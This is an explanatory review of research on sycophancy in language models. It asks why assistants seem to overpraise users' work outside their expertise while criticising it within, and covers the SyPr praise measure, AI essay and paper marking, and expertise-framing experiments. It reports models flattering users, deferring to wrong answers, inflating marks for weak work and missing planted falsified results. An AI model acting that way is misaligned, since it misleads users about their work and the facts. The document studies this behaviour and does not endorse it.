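# Sycophancy in language models: inflated praise outside a user's expertise and criticism within it

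## What the pattern is, and four ways to explain it

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users more than the facts or the quality of their work justify. Researchers began measuring it in the early 2020s, mostly by testing whether a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude gives up a correct answer when the user prefers a wrong one. Taken together, users' complaints suggest a more specific form, in which assistants seem to praise a user's weak work in fields she doesn't know but criticise her claims in the field she knows well.

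Suppose a hydrologist shows an assistant an argument from her own field. She claims that the official estimate of a river's flood risk must be too low because the river had two "hundred-year" floods (floods with a one per cent chance of happening in any given year) within a single decade. The assistant replies courteously and immediately points out the flaw, which is that she chose the river because it had flooded. Among a thousand rivers with correct estimates, about four will have two such floods in a given decade by chance, and anyone looking for flooded rivers will find those four.

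The same evening, she submits an essay on *Hamlet*, a play she last read at school. She argues that Hamlet delays his revenge because he is sad, but she quotes nothing from the play and considers no other reading. A literature teacher would have returned it for revision, but the assistant calls it perceptive and nuanced and suggests a stronger closing sentence.

### How developers train an assistant

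In pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust a neural network so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. The network learns grammar, facts and ways of arguing, as well as how people write flattery and stern criticism. It does not yet behave like an assistant and may continue a question with more questions, so developers usually then train it on examples of good conversations.

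In the next stage, the model writes two or more replies to the same message, and a person, the rater, picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices, called preference data, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people will like a reply. They then adjust the assistant so that its replies score highly on the reward model. This last step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

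The procedure doesn't ensure that the rater knows the subject. *Yes boss the AI that always agrees with you is not helping*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes many raters as untrained, anonymous and quick. Developers can also use a model as the rater. In one case described in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Claude wrote two replies to each of a set of made-up requests for relationship advice, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the first had followed the company's written account of how Claude should behave.

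### Agreement, validation and praise

"Sycophancy" covers behaviours that need not occur together. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. If a model repeats the 5 but gives the right answer when nobody has suggested a wrong one, its agreement is sycophantic. If it tells this user "You are brilliant", its praise is sycophantic, whatever it then says about the sum. Sycophantic agreement is deference, in which the model adopts the user's claim or drops a correct answer because the user or a cited authority holds another view.

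Emotional validation also differs from praise. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, contrast "I understand why you feel that way", which accepts a feeling without judging anybody's work, with "That is a brilliant insight", which judges the user's thinking. A reply can flatter the user while contradicting her. This difference between praise and agreement matters for the hydrologist, because her flood argument makes a claim that the model can accept or reject, while her essay mostly calls for an assessment.

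*What Counts as AI Sycophancy* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours in them in two ways. The first is by whether the model is responding to the user's position or to the user as a person. The second is by whether the behaviour is expressed openly or indirectly, through tone, framing or omission. The numbers in the table are counts of papers, and a paper can count in several cells.

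| What the reply responds to | Open form | Indirect form |
|---|---|---|
| Position: checkable claims | Contradicts a correct answer to side with the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a flawed premise (11) |
| Position: opinions and interpretations | Adopts or endorses the user's view (30) | Frames, hedges or omits in favour of the user's leaning (16) |
| Person: traits and abilities | Praises the user's ability, character, reasoning or work (12) | Lowers standards or fits feedback to the user's presumed competence (1) |
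| Person: emotions | Endorses feelings whether or not the situation warrants it (11) | Puts comfort ahead of feedback the user may dislike (5) |

The cell closest to the hydrologist's experience contains only one paper. Most findings on sycophancy come from the top left cell, where a user asserts something false and the model gives way. Those findings may not apply to a weak essay that nobody has made a claim about. Researchers also classify praise differently. Ye and colleagues treat it as a response to the person, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues count it as a response to positions too, because most of the praise they recorded was for the user's answers and arguments.

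Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written papers in the review, to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these researchers, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less about what it is. The ratings averaged across all 106 were very reliable (0.96, where 1 is perfect), but one expert's ratings poorly predicted another's (0.18). Unwarranted praise was one of the clearer cases, scoring 1.74. Yielding to the user through tone or by holding back critique scored 0.21. Indirect behaviours toward the person, which include giving simpler answers to users who seem less educated, averaged 0.14, close to neutral.

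So most experts would call the reply to the *Hamlet* essay sycophantic if they judged it by its praise, but many would hesitate if they judged it by how it quietly lowered the standard for a presumed beginner. They agreed more about causes, with 88.7% naming RLHF or other learning from preferences as the main one. This is informed opinion and doesn't replace an experiment.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic when three conditions hold together. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a self-image; the reply shifts toward that cue; and the shift reduces accuracy, compromises independent reasoning or omits a correction the user needed. Warmth and politeness alone do not qualify. The test for the third condition is whether a knowledgeable and honest adviser would have said something materially different. In the essay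 example, such an adviser would plainly have mentioned the missing quotations.

### Inflation and the asymmetry

A warm reply is weak evidence of sycophancy unless we know how good the work was. Several experts in the subject therefore score the text without knowing who wrote it. Inflation is the model's score minus the experts' average score. The asymmetry is inflation outside the user's field minus inflation inside it.

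Suppose the experts give the flood argument 50 out of 100 and the model gives it 55. Inflation in the hydrologist's own field is then 5. Suppose also that the experts give the *Hamlet* essay 45 and the model gives it 80. Inflation outside her field is then 35, and the asymmetry is 35 − 5 = 30.

The tone of the replies can easily mislead, as small changes to these figures show. If the experts had thought the essay worth 78, the model's 80 would be about right and the asymmetry would be −3, although the hydrologist would have received the same compliments. A model that overrated both texts by 35 marks would be badly sycophantic but have no asymmetry. Harshness inside the user's field can also produce the pattern. If the model had given the flood argument 40, ten marks below the experts, the asymmetry would grow to 45 with no extra praise.

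The experts must not know who wrote the work, because people also go easy on beginners, often rightly. Vennemeyer and colleagues give the example of a five-year-old and an engineer who each solve a simple sum. Strong encouragement suits the child but looks silly when given to the engineer. Praise is excessive when it goes beyond what is warranted by both the quality of the work and what can be expected of its author. A reply can therefore inflate a novice's mark without excess praise if it says the work is good for someone who last read the play at school. Without that qualification, the reply misleads her.

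### What users report

First-hand accounts of the pattern each describe only half of it. In *I Trust LLMs More When They Tell Me I'm Wrong*, an essay from August 2026, Willems describes growing more apprehensive the further a conversation moved outside the writer's expertise without pushback. In one exchange, the model accepted every premise, including ones Willems had little confidence in. Willems was relieved when it finally rejected a claim, because that showed it could disagree. The essay complains about agreement more than praise, and it covers only topics outside Willems's expertise.

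*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a post on the forum LessWrong, addresses people further outside their expertise. They believe they have made a discovery with a model's help, typically in physics, mathematics or the study of consciousness, but they have published no peer-reviewed research in the area. The model may have told them that they or their discovery are brilliant and important.

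In *Advanced AI sycophancy*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke describes getting criticism on work he knew well. When he showed a model drafts for his blog, it would suggest changing the order of his argument, but a fresh copy of the same model, shown the new order, would sometimes recommend the old one. The criticism was shallow, and he suspects that such criticism is a way to please people who dislike open praise.

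Other accounts do not fit the pattern. In June 2024 Molly White, a professional writer, complained that the models she had used never criticised her writing harshly and would never tell her to throw a piece away and start again. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum from July to December 2025. One user who asked about React, a toolkit for building web pages, got a compliment on the depth of the question before any answer. Another, who was building a startup, gave the assistant deliberately bad business ideas and found that it backed them all.

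*Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026) reproduces an exchange that readers can judge without expertise. Gary Smith told a model that he wanted to discuss a new version of tic-tac-toe, "90-degree tic-tac-toe". The model called the idea intriguing before he had explained it. The new version only rotates the usual grid by ninety degrees, which doesn't change the game.

None of these accounts compares replies to the same person on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. They also tend to omit the information needed to calculate how inflated the praise was. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* collects replies from a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, including one that called a user a "bloodhound of beauty" for remarking that a vase recalled a photograph by Josef Sudek. The praise is plainly absurd, but the anecdote doesn't indicate whether the user knew much about photography or whether the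 comparison was good. People who post about flattery have also usually been annoyed by it. The accounts are evidence that both kinds of reply occur, but not of how often or to whom.

### Four explanations

If the pattern is real, it could come from the model's picture of the user, from the subject, from how people write, or from what users can notice.

On the adaptation account, the model works out what the user knows and adjusts its standard. It infers from the hydrologist's vocabulary that she is a specialist in one conversation, and from her hesitant remarks about *Hamlet* that she is a beginner in the other. It then treats the specialist as a colleague who wants errors found and the beginner as someone who needs encouragement. Goedecke suspects that a model quickly gets a sense of the user's capabilities and pitches its feedback to match. If this account is right, changing only what the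 model learns about a text's author should change the mark. The *Hamlet* essay should get a lower mark when a professor of English submits it, and the asymmetry should disappear when the model has no information about authors.

A model that reacts to a user's expertise might just as well become more deferential as more critical. If it became more deferential, it would criticize the hydrologist less when she talks about floods, and the asymmetry would be negative. Evidence that models detect who the user is therefore supports the adaptation account only if experts get tougher treatment.

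Models respond to information about users in some ways. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes excessive affirmation from mirroring the user's outlook, and reports that mirroring increases only when the model can infer that outlook correctly. In a statement about the withdrawn version of GPT-4o, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that memory of earlier chats can make sycophancy worse. But when users make plain factual claims, saying they are experts has very little effect. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 models with users who called themselves experts in the area, experts in another area or not experts at all, and accuracy differed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models sided with users' wrong opinions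 63.7% of the time on average, and that the user's stated level of expertise changed the rate by no more than 4.4% for any model. Both results concern short answers to questions with a right answer. They may not apply to essays, because a page of expert prose gives a model more evidence of expertise than a user's claim to be an expert.

The subject account explains the pattern without reference to the user. It holds that models praise work in interpretive subjects, where quality is a matter of judgement, more generously than work in checkable subjects such as arithmetic or chemistry, where someone can mark an answer right or wrong. The hydrologist would then see the pattern only because her own field is checkable and the unfamiliar one is interpretive. A Shakespeare scholar who submitted the same two texts would get the same marks, and so would find the assistant generous in the scholar's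 own field and strict outside it. With the invented figures, the asymmetry would be 5 − 35 = −30. The adaptation account predicts instead that the scholar, like the hydrologist, would be treated more generously in the unfamiliar field, because the assistant adjusts its generosity to the author.

There is good evidence that sycophancy differs greatly between subjects. In tests by Vennemeyer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excess praise in 41.9% of its replies on moral reasoning and 0.3% of its replies on chemistry. Anthropic studied real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and found sycophantic behaviour in 9% overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic's figures need some care because an automatic grader produced them and they concern life advice, where there may be no piece of work to mark. People asking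 about relationships also argued back more often (in 21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere), and sycophancy was twice as common when they did. Part of the difference may therefore come from how people behave in these conversations.

If the subject account is right, "sycophancy" is a slightly awkward word for the pattern. The rule Li and colleagues propose begins with a cue from the user, but a model that overpraises every essay on *Hamlet* needs only the essay. Its praise would still exceed what the work justifies, so the definition at the head of this section covers it. But fixing it would mean making the model better at marking essays, since teaching it to ignore its user would not help.

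A third possible explanation, the precision account, is that the model criticises precise claims and praises vague ones because precise claims are easier to contradict. The hydrologist writes about her own field in numbers, dates and return periods. About *Hamlet* she writes that the prince is sad, which is hard to refute because it commits her to so little. This account can be tested by changing how precise her claims are while keeping the author and subject the same. If she claimed instead that Hamlet never has an opportunity to kill the king, the assistant could point to the scene in which he finds the king at prayer. If she made her flood argument vaguer, saying only that rivers are becoming less predictable, the assistant should criticise it less.

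This would produce inflation, rather than just friendlier replies, only if human experts penalize vagueness more than models do. That seems likely, but there is little evidence for it. A commenter under *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* remarks that most such breakthroughs are guesses without numbers, which fits the account but doesn't test it. An example from Vennemeyer and colleagues is somewhat better evidence. They gave Claude a grammatical but empty sentence about the universe as "the ground of a jumble of balance", and it found the sentence poetic and the tension in it interesting. But the sentence also belongs to an interpretive subject, so the praise could be due to the subject rather than the vagueness.

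The detection account places the cause in the reader rather than the model. Perhaps the assistant flatters the hydrologist equally in every field. In hydrology she recognizes the compliments as flattery, skips them and remembers the objections. She can't tell that the praise for her *Hamlet* essay is undeserved, so she believes it until someone who knows the play reads the essay. Experts marking both texts blind would then find the praise equally inflated for each, and the asymmetry, as defined, would be zero, though her impression of it would be sincere. Awkwardly for this account, people who can spot flattery only in their own field should complain of it mostly there, as the React user did. The account explains why praise elsewhere goes unchallenged, but users could report that the assistant overpraised their work in an unfamiliar field only after getting a second opinion.

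The idea resembles what the novelist Michael Crichton called Gell-Mann amnesia, in which readers notice the errors in newspaper stories about their own subject, then trust the rest of the paper. Nielsen, in *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*, applies it to AI. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier* (2025) proposes a similar conceptual model in which experts catch and correct sycophantic answers while novices feed their errors back in, but it doesn't test that step. Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users doing something similar by checking the assistant against things they already knew, such as the real quality of their own writing. Some also posed as a different person to see whether the verdict changed.

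One experiment supports half of the detection account, the claim that people who do not know a subject miss the sycophancy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared two chatbots on problem-solving tasks, one that always echoed the user's beliefs and one that corrected them. Most of the 24 participants did not detect the excessive sycophancy. All were novices, so the study could not show whether specialists would notice it. It also tested agreement, which may be harder to notice than effusive praise.

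These explanations can all be true at once, and a single user's experience cannot distinguish between them, because her field, her prose and her ability to judge the reply change together. No published study appears to have compared a model's marks with those of experts marking blind, using one person's work from inside and outside their field. The closest is an experiment by Vennemeyer and colleagues, which paired personas (descriptions or chat histories that tell the model who the user is) with contributions of known quality in six subject areas, so that the model saw the same text attributed to both weak and strong authors. In the checkable subjects, Claude praised somewhat less often as the persona's ability rose, as the adaptation account predicts. In the interpretive subjects, which include that of the *Hamlet* essay, ability made hardly any difference. But the experiment did not test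 the same persona in both a familiar and an unfamiliar field, and because every persona submitted the same ready-made texts, it could not show whether people write differently in their own field.

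## Measuring whether praise is deserved

Earlier studies of flattery often asked a language model for its overall impression of a reply, or searched the reply for complimentary phrases. Neither method takes much account of whether the user had earned the praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues built a measure called SyPr, which estimates how much praise a reply contains and subtracts an estimate of how much the user's contribution warranted.

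### How SyPr scores a reply

First, a language model goes through only the reply, sentence by sentence, and identifies praise, meaning any positive evaluation of the user or the user's work. It labels each compliment as about the person, the user's approach to the task or the result, and rates its strength from 0 to 1. A plain confirmation that an answer is correct counts as the weakest praise. The observed praise, P, is the sum of these strengths, so a reply with several warm compliments can score well above 1.

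Two more numbers, V and E, range from 0 to 1. V is the quality of the user's contribution. Answers in arithmetic, chemistry and economics score 1 if right and 0 if wrong, while moral reasoning is scored with an existing rubric. E is the score expected of someone like this user, which GPT-5.4 estimated from the persona and four sample questions.

The difference V − E is the user's relative performance. It is positive when she does better than expected, and the warranted praise, W, rises with it:

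W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. α is the upper limit on warranted praise, β₀ sets how much praise is warranted when someone performs exactly as expected, and β₁ sets how steeply that amount rises as performance improves. Excess praise is max(0, P − W), so a reply that praises too little scores zero rather than a negative number.

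Suppose that α = 1, β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 4, and that a weak essay of quality 0.3 gets a reply containing 0.8 units of praise. If the author is a novice with an expected ability of 0.2, she has done slightly better than expected, so the warranted praise is σ(0.4), or 0.60, and the excess is 0.20. If the author is an expert with an expected ability of 0.8, the warranted praise is σ(−2), or 0.12, and the excess is 0.68, more than three times as large for the same essay and reply.

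Vennemeyer and colleagues estimated the real parameters from human judgements, which gave W = 3.22 · σ(−1.34 + 4.23(V − E)) for each of the three kinds of praise. Novices deserve more praise under these values. If all the praise is of one kind, the novice's essay now warrants 0.92 units, so the reply isn't excessive. The expert's essay warrants 0.10, which leaves an excess of 0.70.

In the fitted formula, quality matters only relative to what was expected, so a wrong answer can, oddly, warrant almost as much praise as a right one. GPT-5.4 predicted that a five-year-old would get none of the chemistry questions right and a chemistry professor would get 96% right. By the formula, a wrong answer from the child warrants 0.67 units of praise and a right answer from the professor 0.76.

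That is a reasonable rule for encouragement, since the child has done no worse than anyone expected. But it doesn't measure whether the reply assessed her answer accurately. A reply that encourages her and corrects the mistake can get the same score as one that encourages her and leaves it uncorrected.

The same feature limits what we can learn from SyPr about the hydrologist. An assistant that followed the fitted curve exactly would praise her essay on *Hamlet* more freely than equally weak work in hydrology. This is the pattern users complain about, but SyPr would show no excess. To find out whether the assistant misled her about the essay, we would still need to measure inflation, which compares the model's mark with the experts' marks regardless of who wrote the piece.

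### Agreement with human judges

Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 according to whether the praise was excessive. They agreed on 92.9% of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74. They used about two-thirds of the labels to fit the formula and the rest to test it.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a measure gives a higher score to a randomly chosen reply that the human judges called excessive than to a randomly chosen reply they called acceptable. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. SyPr reached an AUROC of 0.919. GPT-5.4 reached 0.700 when given the whole conversation and asked to grade the sycophantic praise in it on a five-point scale.

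Most of that improvement comes from counting compliments carefully. Observed praise alone scored 0.851, and adjusting for quality raised this only to 0.863. Adjusting for expected ability produced the rest of the gain, but this part is less impressive than it looks. The judges saw who the user was supposed to be, and under their guidelines, praise fit for a novice could be exaggerated for an expert. Their ratings were therefore likely to agree with a formula that made the same allowance.

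Agreement was lower when two American schoolteachers, both with more than 30 years in the classroom, labelled replies without having seen the framework. Their kappa was 0.58 with each other and averaged 0.45 with the researchers. Measured against the teachers' labels, SyPr's AUROC fell to 0.843, though it still beat the plain count of praise (0.758) and the GPT-5.4 judge (0.699). SyPr is therefore fairly good at ranking replies from less to more excessive. The percentage of replies it classifies as excessive is less reliable, because that depends on what two researchers counted as excessive.

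### What the models overpraised

The full test has 13,200 items across six subjects. Three subjects have checkable answers: school arithmetic, chemistry and economics. Each has 20 questions, and 25 personas each submit a right and a wrong answer to every question. The other three are interpretive: moral reasoning and two collections of profound-sounding nonsense, one philosophical and one corporate. Each has 20 tasks, and 20 personas each submit a low-, a medium- and a high-quality contribution to every task. Every combination appears both with and without the question "What do you think?" at the end.

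Overall, SyPr found excess praise in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rates varied widely by subject. Claude's rate was 1.3% on economics, close to the 0.3% already reported for chemistry, but 41.9% on moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek 67.7%.

The researchers also labeled a much smaller sample themselves and found the same division. The table gives the percentage of replies in which they found excessive praise.

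| Subject | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Chemistry | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| School arithmetic | 2.8 | 17.0 |
| Profound-sounding statements | 26.2 | 25.0 |
| Moral reasoning | 49.6 | 29.6 |

For Claude, the gap is much narrower here than in the automatic scores. Claude overpraised about five times as often in moral reasoning as in chemistry, whereas the ratio in the automatic scores is about 140. It would also be a mistake to treat all checkable subjects alike, since Claude overpraised about three times as often in arithmetic as in chemistry. This may be because congratulating an engineer on an easy sum is excessive even when the sum is right.

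These results favour the subject account, which holds that models are more generous wherever quality is a matter of judgement. But they don't isolate the effect of the subject, because the kind of contribution also changed. In chemistry the user picked an option from a list, while in moral reasoning she wrote out an argument, which gives a model far more to compliment. The user said she found the profound-sounding statements profound, so praising them also meant agreeing with her. A fairer test would compare essays on chemistry with essays on ethics.

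As in the *Hamlet* example, models mostly overpraised people for insight, calling ordinary contributions nuanced, original or sophisticated. They were much less likely to overpraise someone for getting a task done.

The evidence for the adaptation account, in which the model adjusts its standard to the user, is weaker. In the checkable subjects, 67.7% of Claude's replies to the least able personas contained some praise, compared with about 51% of its replies to the most able. Qwen's rate fell from 63.6% to about 52%, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 55% and 60%. Half of the submitted answers were right, and confirming a right answer counts as praise, so a model that only confirmed right answers would have a praise rate of about 50%. Claude and Qwen were close to that rate with the most able personas and added some encouragement for the least able.

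In the interpretive subjects, the persona's ability made little difference to how many compliments any model gave weak work. But this part of the test included few real beginners. When GPT-5.4 estimated the personas' expected ability from their chat histories, it put eight of the ten moral-reasoning personas between 0.71 and 0.86, while its chemistry estimates ran from 0.02 to 0.92. A model that treated novices very differently from experts would therefore have had less opportunity to show it in moral reasoning.

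The rate of excess praise also depended on how the model learned about the user, but the direction of the effect varied by model. Qwen's rate fell from 36.2% when the persona stated who she was to 21.9% when this emerged from earlier conversation. GPT-5.4's rate also fell, but Claude's and DeepSeek's rose.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then sorted the replies into ten groups by how much praise the contribution warranted. For GPT-5.4, average warranted praise, added over the three kinds, rose nearly 200-fold, from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, while the average praise it gave varied only between 0.43 and 1.87. The figure for the highest group means little because SyPr never penalizes a reply for praising too little, so the fitting doesn't check whether 8.12 units would be a sensible amount to give. The lowest group is more informative, since contributions that deserved almost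 no praise received at least ten times what they warranted.

Adding "What do you think?" raised the rate of excess praise from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude, from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen and from 29.1% to 35.6% for DeepSeek. The paper gives 7.1% and 15.2% for GPT-5.4, but one of these must be wrong, since the two halves of the test are the same size and the figures don't average to the model's overall 15.1%. The higher rates are probably the ones that matter to users, because people who show an assistant an essay usually want its opinion. They may be less likely to ask for one about a claim in their own field. If the hydrologist states her flood argument as a fact but asks for an opinion on her essay, the wording alone could shift praise towards the essay.

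### Sycophancy in requests for advice

Anthropic studied about 38,000 requests for guidance from March and April 2026 and found that Claude was most sycophantic in conversations about spirituality and relationships. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

Users' more frequent pushback explains little of the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. Sycophancy appeared in 18% of all conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. If those rates held in every topic, the extra pushback would raise the rate for relationships by about half a percentage point. The actual rate is 25%, which is 16 points above the overall 9%. Something else must account for most of that gap, such as the lack of a right answer or Claude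 hearing only one side of a quarrel. If the lack of a right answer is the cause, that would support the subject account. But only one of the classifier's four criteria concerns praise, so the figures may mostly reflect agreement.

The main alternative to SyPr also concerns advice. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's word for the self-image people try to maintain around others. Its test, ELEPHANT, checks whether a reply validates the user's feelings, endorses questionable conduct, hedges, suggests ways of coping instead of action, or accepts the assumptions behind a question. On open-ended requests for advice, eight models validated feelings in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people answering the same requests. The models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, compared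 with 60% for people. A later version of the paper, *ELEPHANT*, covers 11 models and reports that they protected face 45 percentage points more than people did.

Unlike ELEPHANT, SyPr has no human baseline, so we don't know how often a teacher would have overpraised the same moral arguments. But ELEPHANT does not measure praise. When Vennemeyer and colleagues used its scores to predict which replies contained excessive praise, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.763. The emotional validation score alone had an AUROC of 0.481, slightly worse than guessing, so knowing that an assistant sympathizes with a user's feelings barely helps predict whether it will flatter her work.

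### How models mark weak work

Studies of marking come closer to measuring inflation directly, because they compare a model's mark with a human one. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) used 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them again without information identifying the students.

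On average, the models marked slightly more harshly than staff, by 0.8 to 4.2 marks out of 100 depending on the model and the university. But they gave 11.6 marks too many to work that staff had marked below 50, and 11.9 too few to first-class work (70 or above). All three models pulled marks towards about 61. When staff marks for two assignments differed by ten, the models' marks typically differed by about three. Warning the models against bunching their marks in the middle did not make any of them more accurate.

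Some of this apparent inflation would occur with any second marker. A very low mark partly reflects a weak assignment and partly a severe marker, and another person will usually be less severe. If marks average 63, and a second human marker's marks have the same spread as the first's and a correlation of 0.7 with them, work that the first marker gave 45 will get about 50 from the second, on average. The models' pattern implies a mark of about 56. By this rough calculation, the models are at fault for around half of the apparent inflation, though that share depends on how closely human markers agree. Published correlations between markers in British psychology degrees range from 0.47 to 0.93.

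Models' scores bunch together similarly in studies of peer review. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that models mostly scored research papers between 5 and 8 out of 10, and inflated scores more for papers that human reviewers rated low than for papers they rated high. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), reviews written entirely by models gave higher scores than human reviews at every level of paper quality, and the models' scores hardly rose with quality.

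However, not all models are generous towards weak papers. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three models review 300 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference. Human reviewers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each gave the rejected papers a median score of 4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them a median of 6. Unlike the human reviewers, none of the models distinguished the best papers, which the conference had chosen for talks, from those it had accepted only as posters. Papers rejected by such a conference may still be competent, so the results are little evidence of how the models would treat really poor ones.

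Written comments can also fail to distinguish strong papers from weak ones. *PRISM* (2026) compared reviews of accepted and rejected papers and found that human reviewers raised more critical flaws in the rejected ones. It found no significant difference for five automated reviewers. Some models also praise papers effusively. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people.

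Models have tended to mark code more harshly than people do. In a trial reported in *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (Qiu, Azimi and Lensky, 2026), a model's marks for 79 programming submissions averaged 60, while human marks averaged 81, and there was no clear correlation between the two. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven recent models marked 56 student projects, each consisting of code and a short paper. All seven marked lower than the teaching assistants, by between 6 points out of 100 (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 48 (GPT-6 Sol).

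A model can mark harshly without reading closely. Alexander also planted errors in one good project, which the seven models had given 95% on average. The average fell to 92% when he falsified the headline result, and to 93% when he added a causal claim although the analysis could show only an association. The rubric spreads its marks over 26 items, so a single fault could lower the total only by a limited amount. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5, a severe marker, gave the project 82% whether the headline result was true or false. Only invented data lowered marks a lot, because the rubric prescribed a mark of zero for it, and Haiku 4.5 still gave that version 100%.

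An assistant that criticises specialists may not be finding their mistakes. The contradictory advice Sean Goedecke got about the order of his argument could be an example of this.

Comparing replies from different assistants can also mislead users. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, gave 977 Brazilian school essays to 12 models. The models agreed with human markers about equally well on which essays were better, but the most lenient and the most severe differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Switching to a newer version of the same model could shift marks by up to 133 points. If the hydrologist discussed floods with one version and *Hamlet* with the next, the change in tone might be due to the new version rather than to her or her subject.

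### Compression as a fifth explanation

The psychology marks suggest that the users' pattern could arise because the model pulls every mark towards the middle, an explanation that the adaptation, subject, precision and detection accounts all leave out. People usually do weaker work outside their own field, so such a model will overrate their work in unfamiliar fields and underrate it in familiar ones, even if it knows nothing about the users.

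Suppose the hydrologist's best work on floods deserves a first and her essay on *Hamlet* deserves less than 50. A model with the average errors that Corsi and colleagues found would give her 11.9 marks too few in her own field and 11.6 too many outside it, an asymmetry in inflation of 23.5 marks. Those errors could not have come from adapting to a known author or from a change of subject, because the models had no information about who the students were and every assignment was in psychology.

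Fluent writing may add to the effect. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, nearly all linguistic, such as range of vocabulary and sentence structure. The human marks were reliably correlated with five of these features and the models' average mark with 20, although at one of the three universities the models were no more sensitive to them than the staff. An experienced scientist can write well-formed prose about a play she barely remembers, so a marker who gives too much credit for prose will overrate her more than it overrates a student whose prose and argument are both weak.

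Compression can't explain the differences between personas in Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiment, because the model saw the same text from each persona. It could explain much of what users notice in ordinary use, where the quality of their work varies by field. To separate compression from the other explanations, researchers would need to compare pieces that experts had given the same mark. Suppose experts gave 45 to both the hydrologist's essay on *Hamlet* and her essay on floods. If the model gave both essays 56, there would be no asymmetry, and weaker work outside her field would be enough to explain her experience.

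## Does the model treat a self-declared expert differently?

The adaptation account holds that a model adjusts its standard to the person it is talking to. This is easiest to test on plain facts, because nobody has to judge the quality of an essay. Researchers can give a model the same wrong answer from a user who claims to be an expert and from one who admits to being a beginner, then count how often the model accepts it from each. If this account explains users' complaints, the model should reject the wrong answer more often when it comes from the expert.

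### When the user claims to be an expert

Seo and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, with 42,608 questions. Each had a one-word or one-phrase answer, and most were trivia or school science. The 14 models answered each question alone, and again after the user had suggested a right or a wrong answer in one of 21 wordings. Results for the three wordings about the user's own expertise differed by at most 0.02, whether the suggestion was right or wrong, so claiming expertise had little effect on whether the models accepted the suggestion.

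Other changes of wording had much larger effects. The models' average accuracy fell from 0.57 without a suggestion to 0.28 when the user said "We think the answer is X", with X wrong, and then asked what "we" think the answer is. Most of that drop seems to come from the odd final question, because accuracy fell far less when the user began with "We think" but asked what "you" think. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have taken the wording as an invitation to continue the user's scenario.

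The user's confidence also mattered. On the hardest questions, when a user suggested the right answer but was "not very sure", the model answered correctly 38% of the time, compared with about half the time when the user said only "I think". This fits poorly with the adaptation account, because people usually sound surer in their own field. If the hydrologist is certain about floods and hesitant about *Hamlet*, these results suggest the model will defer to her more on floods.

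*When Truth Is Overridden* reached a similar result with fuller self-descriptions. Seven fairly small models answered multiple-choice exam questions while the user backed a wrong option. Some users said they had only just begun to explore the topic, and others said they were recognised authorities on it. The paper reports a maximum change of 4.4%, but its full results contain one well above that, in Pythia, a model without the usual training to follow instructions. Pythia agreed with 51.3% of the beginners' wrong answers and 58.5% of the experts'.

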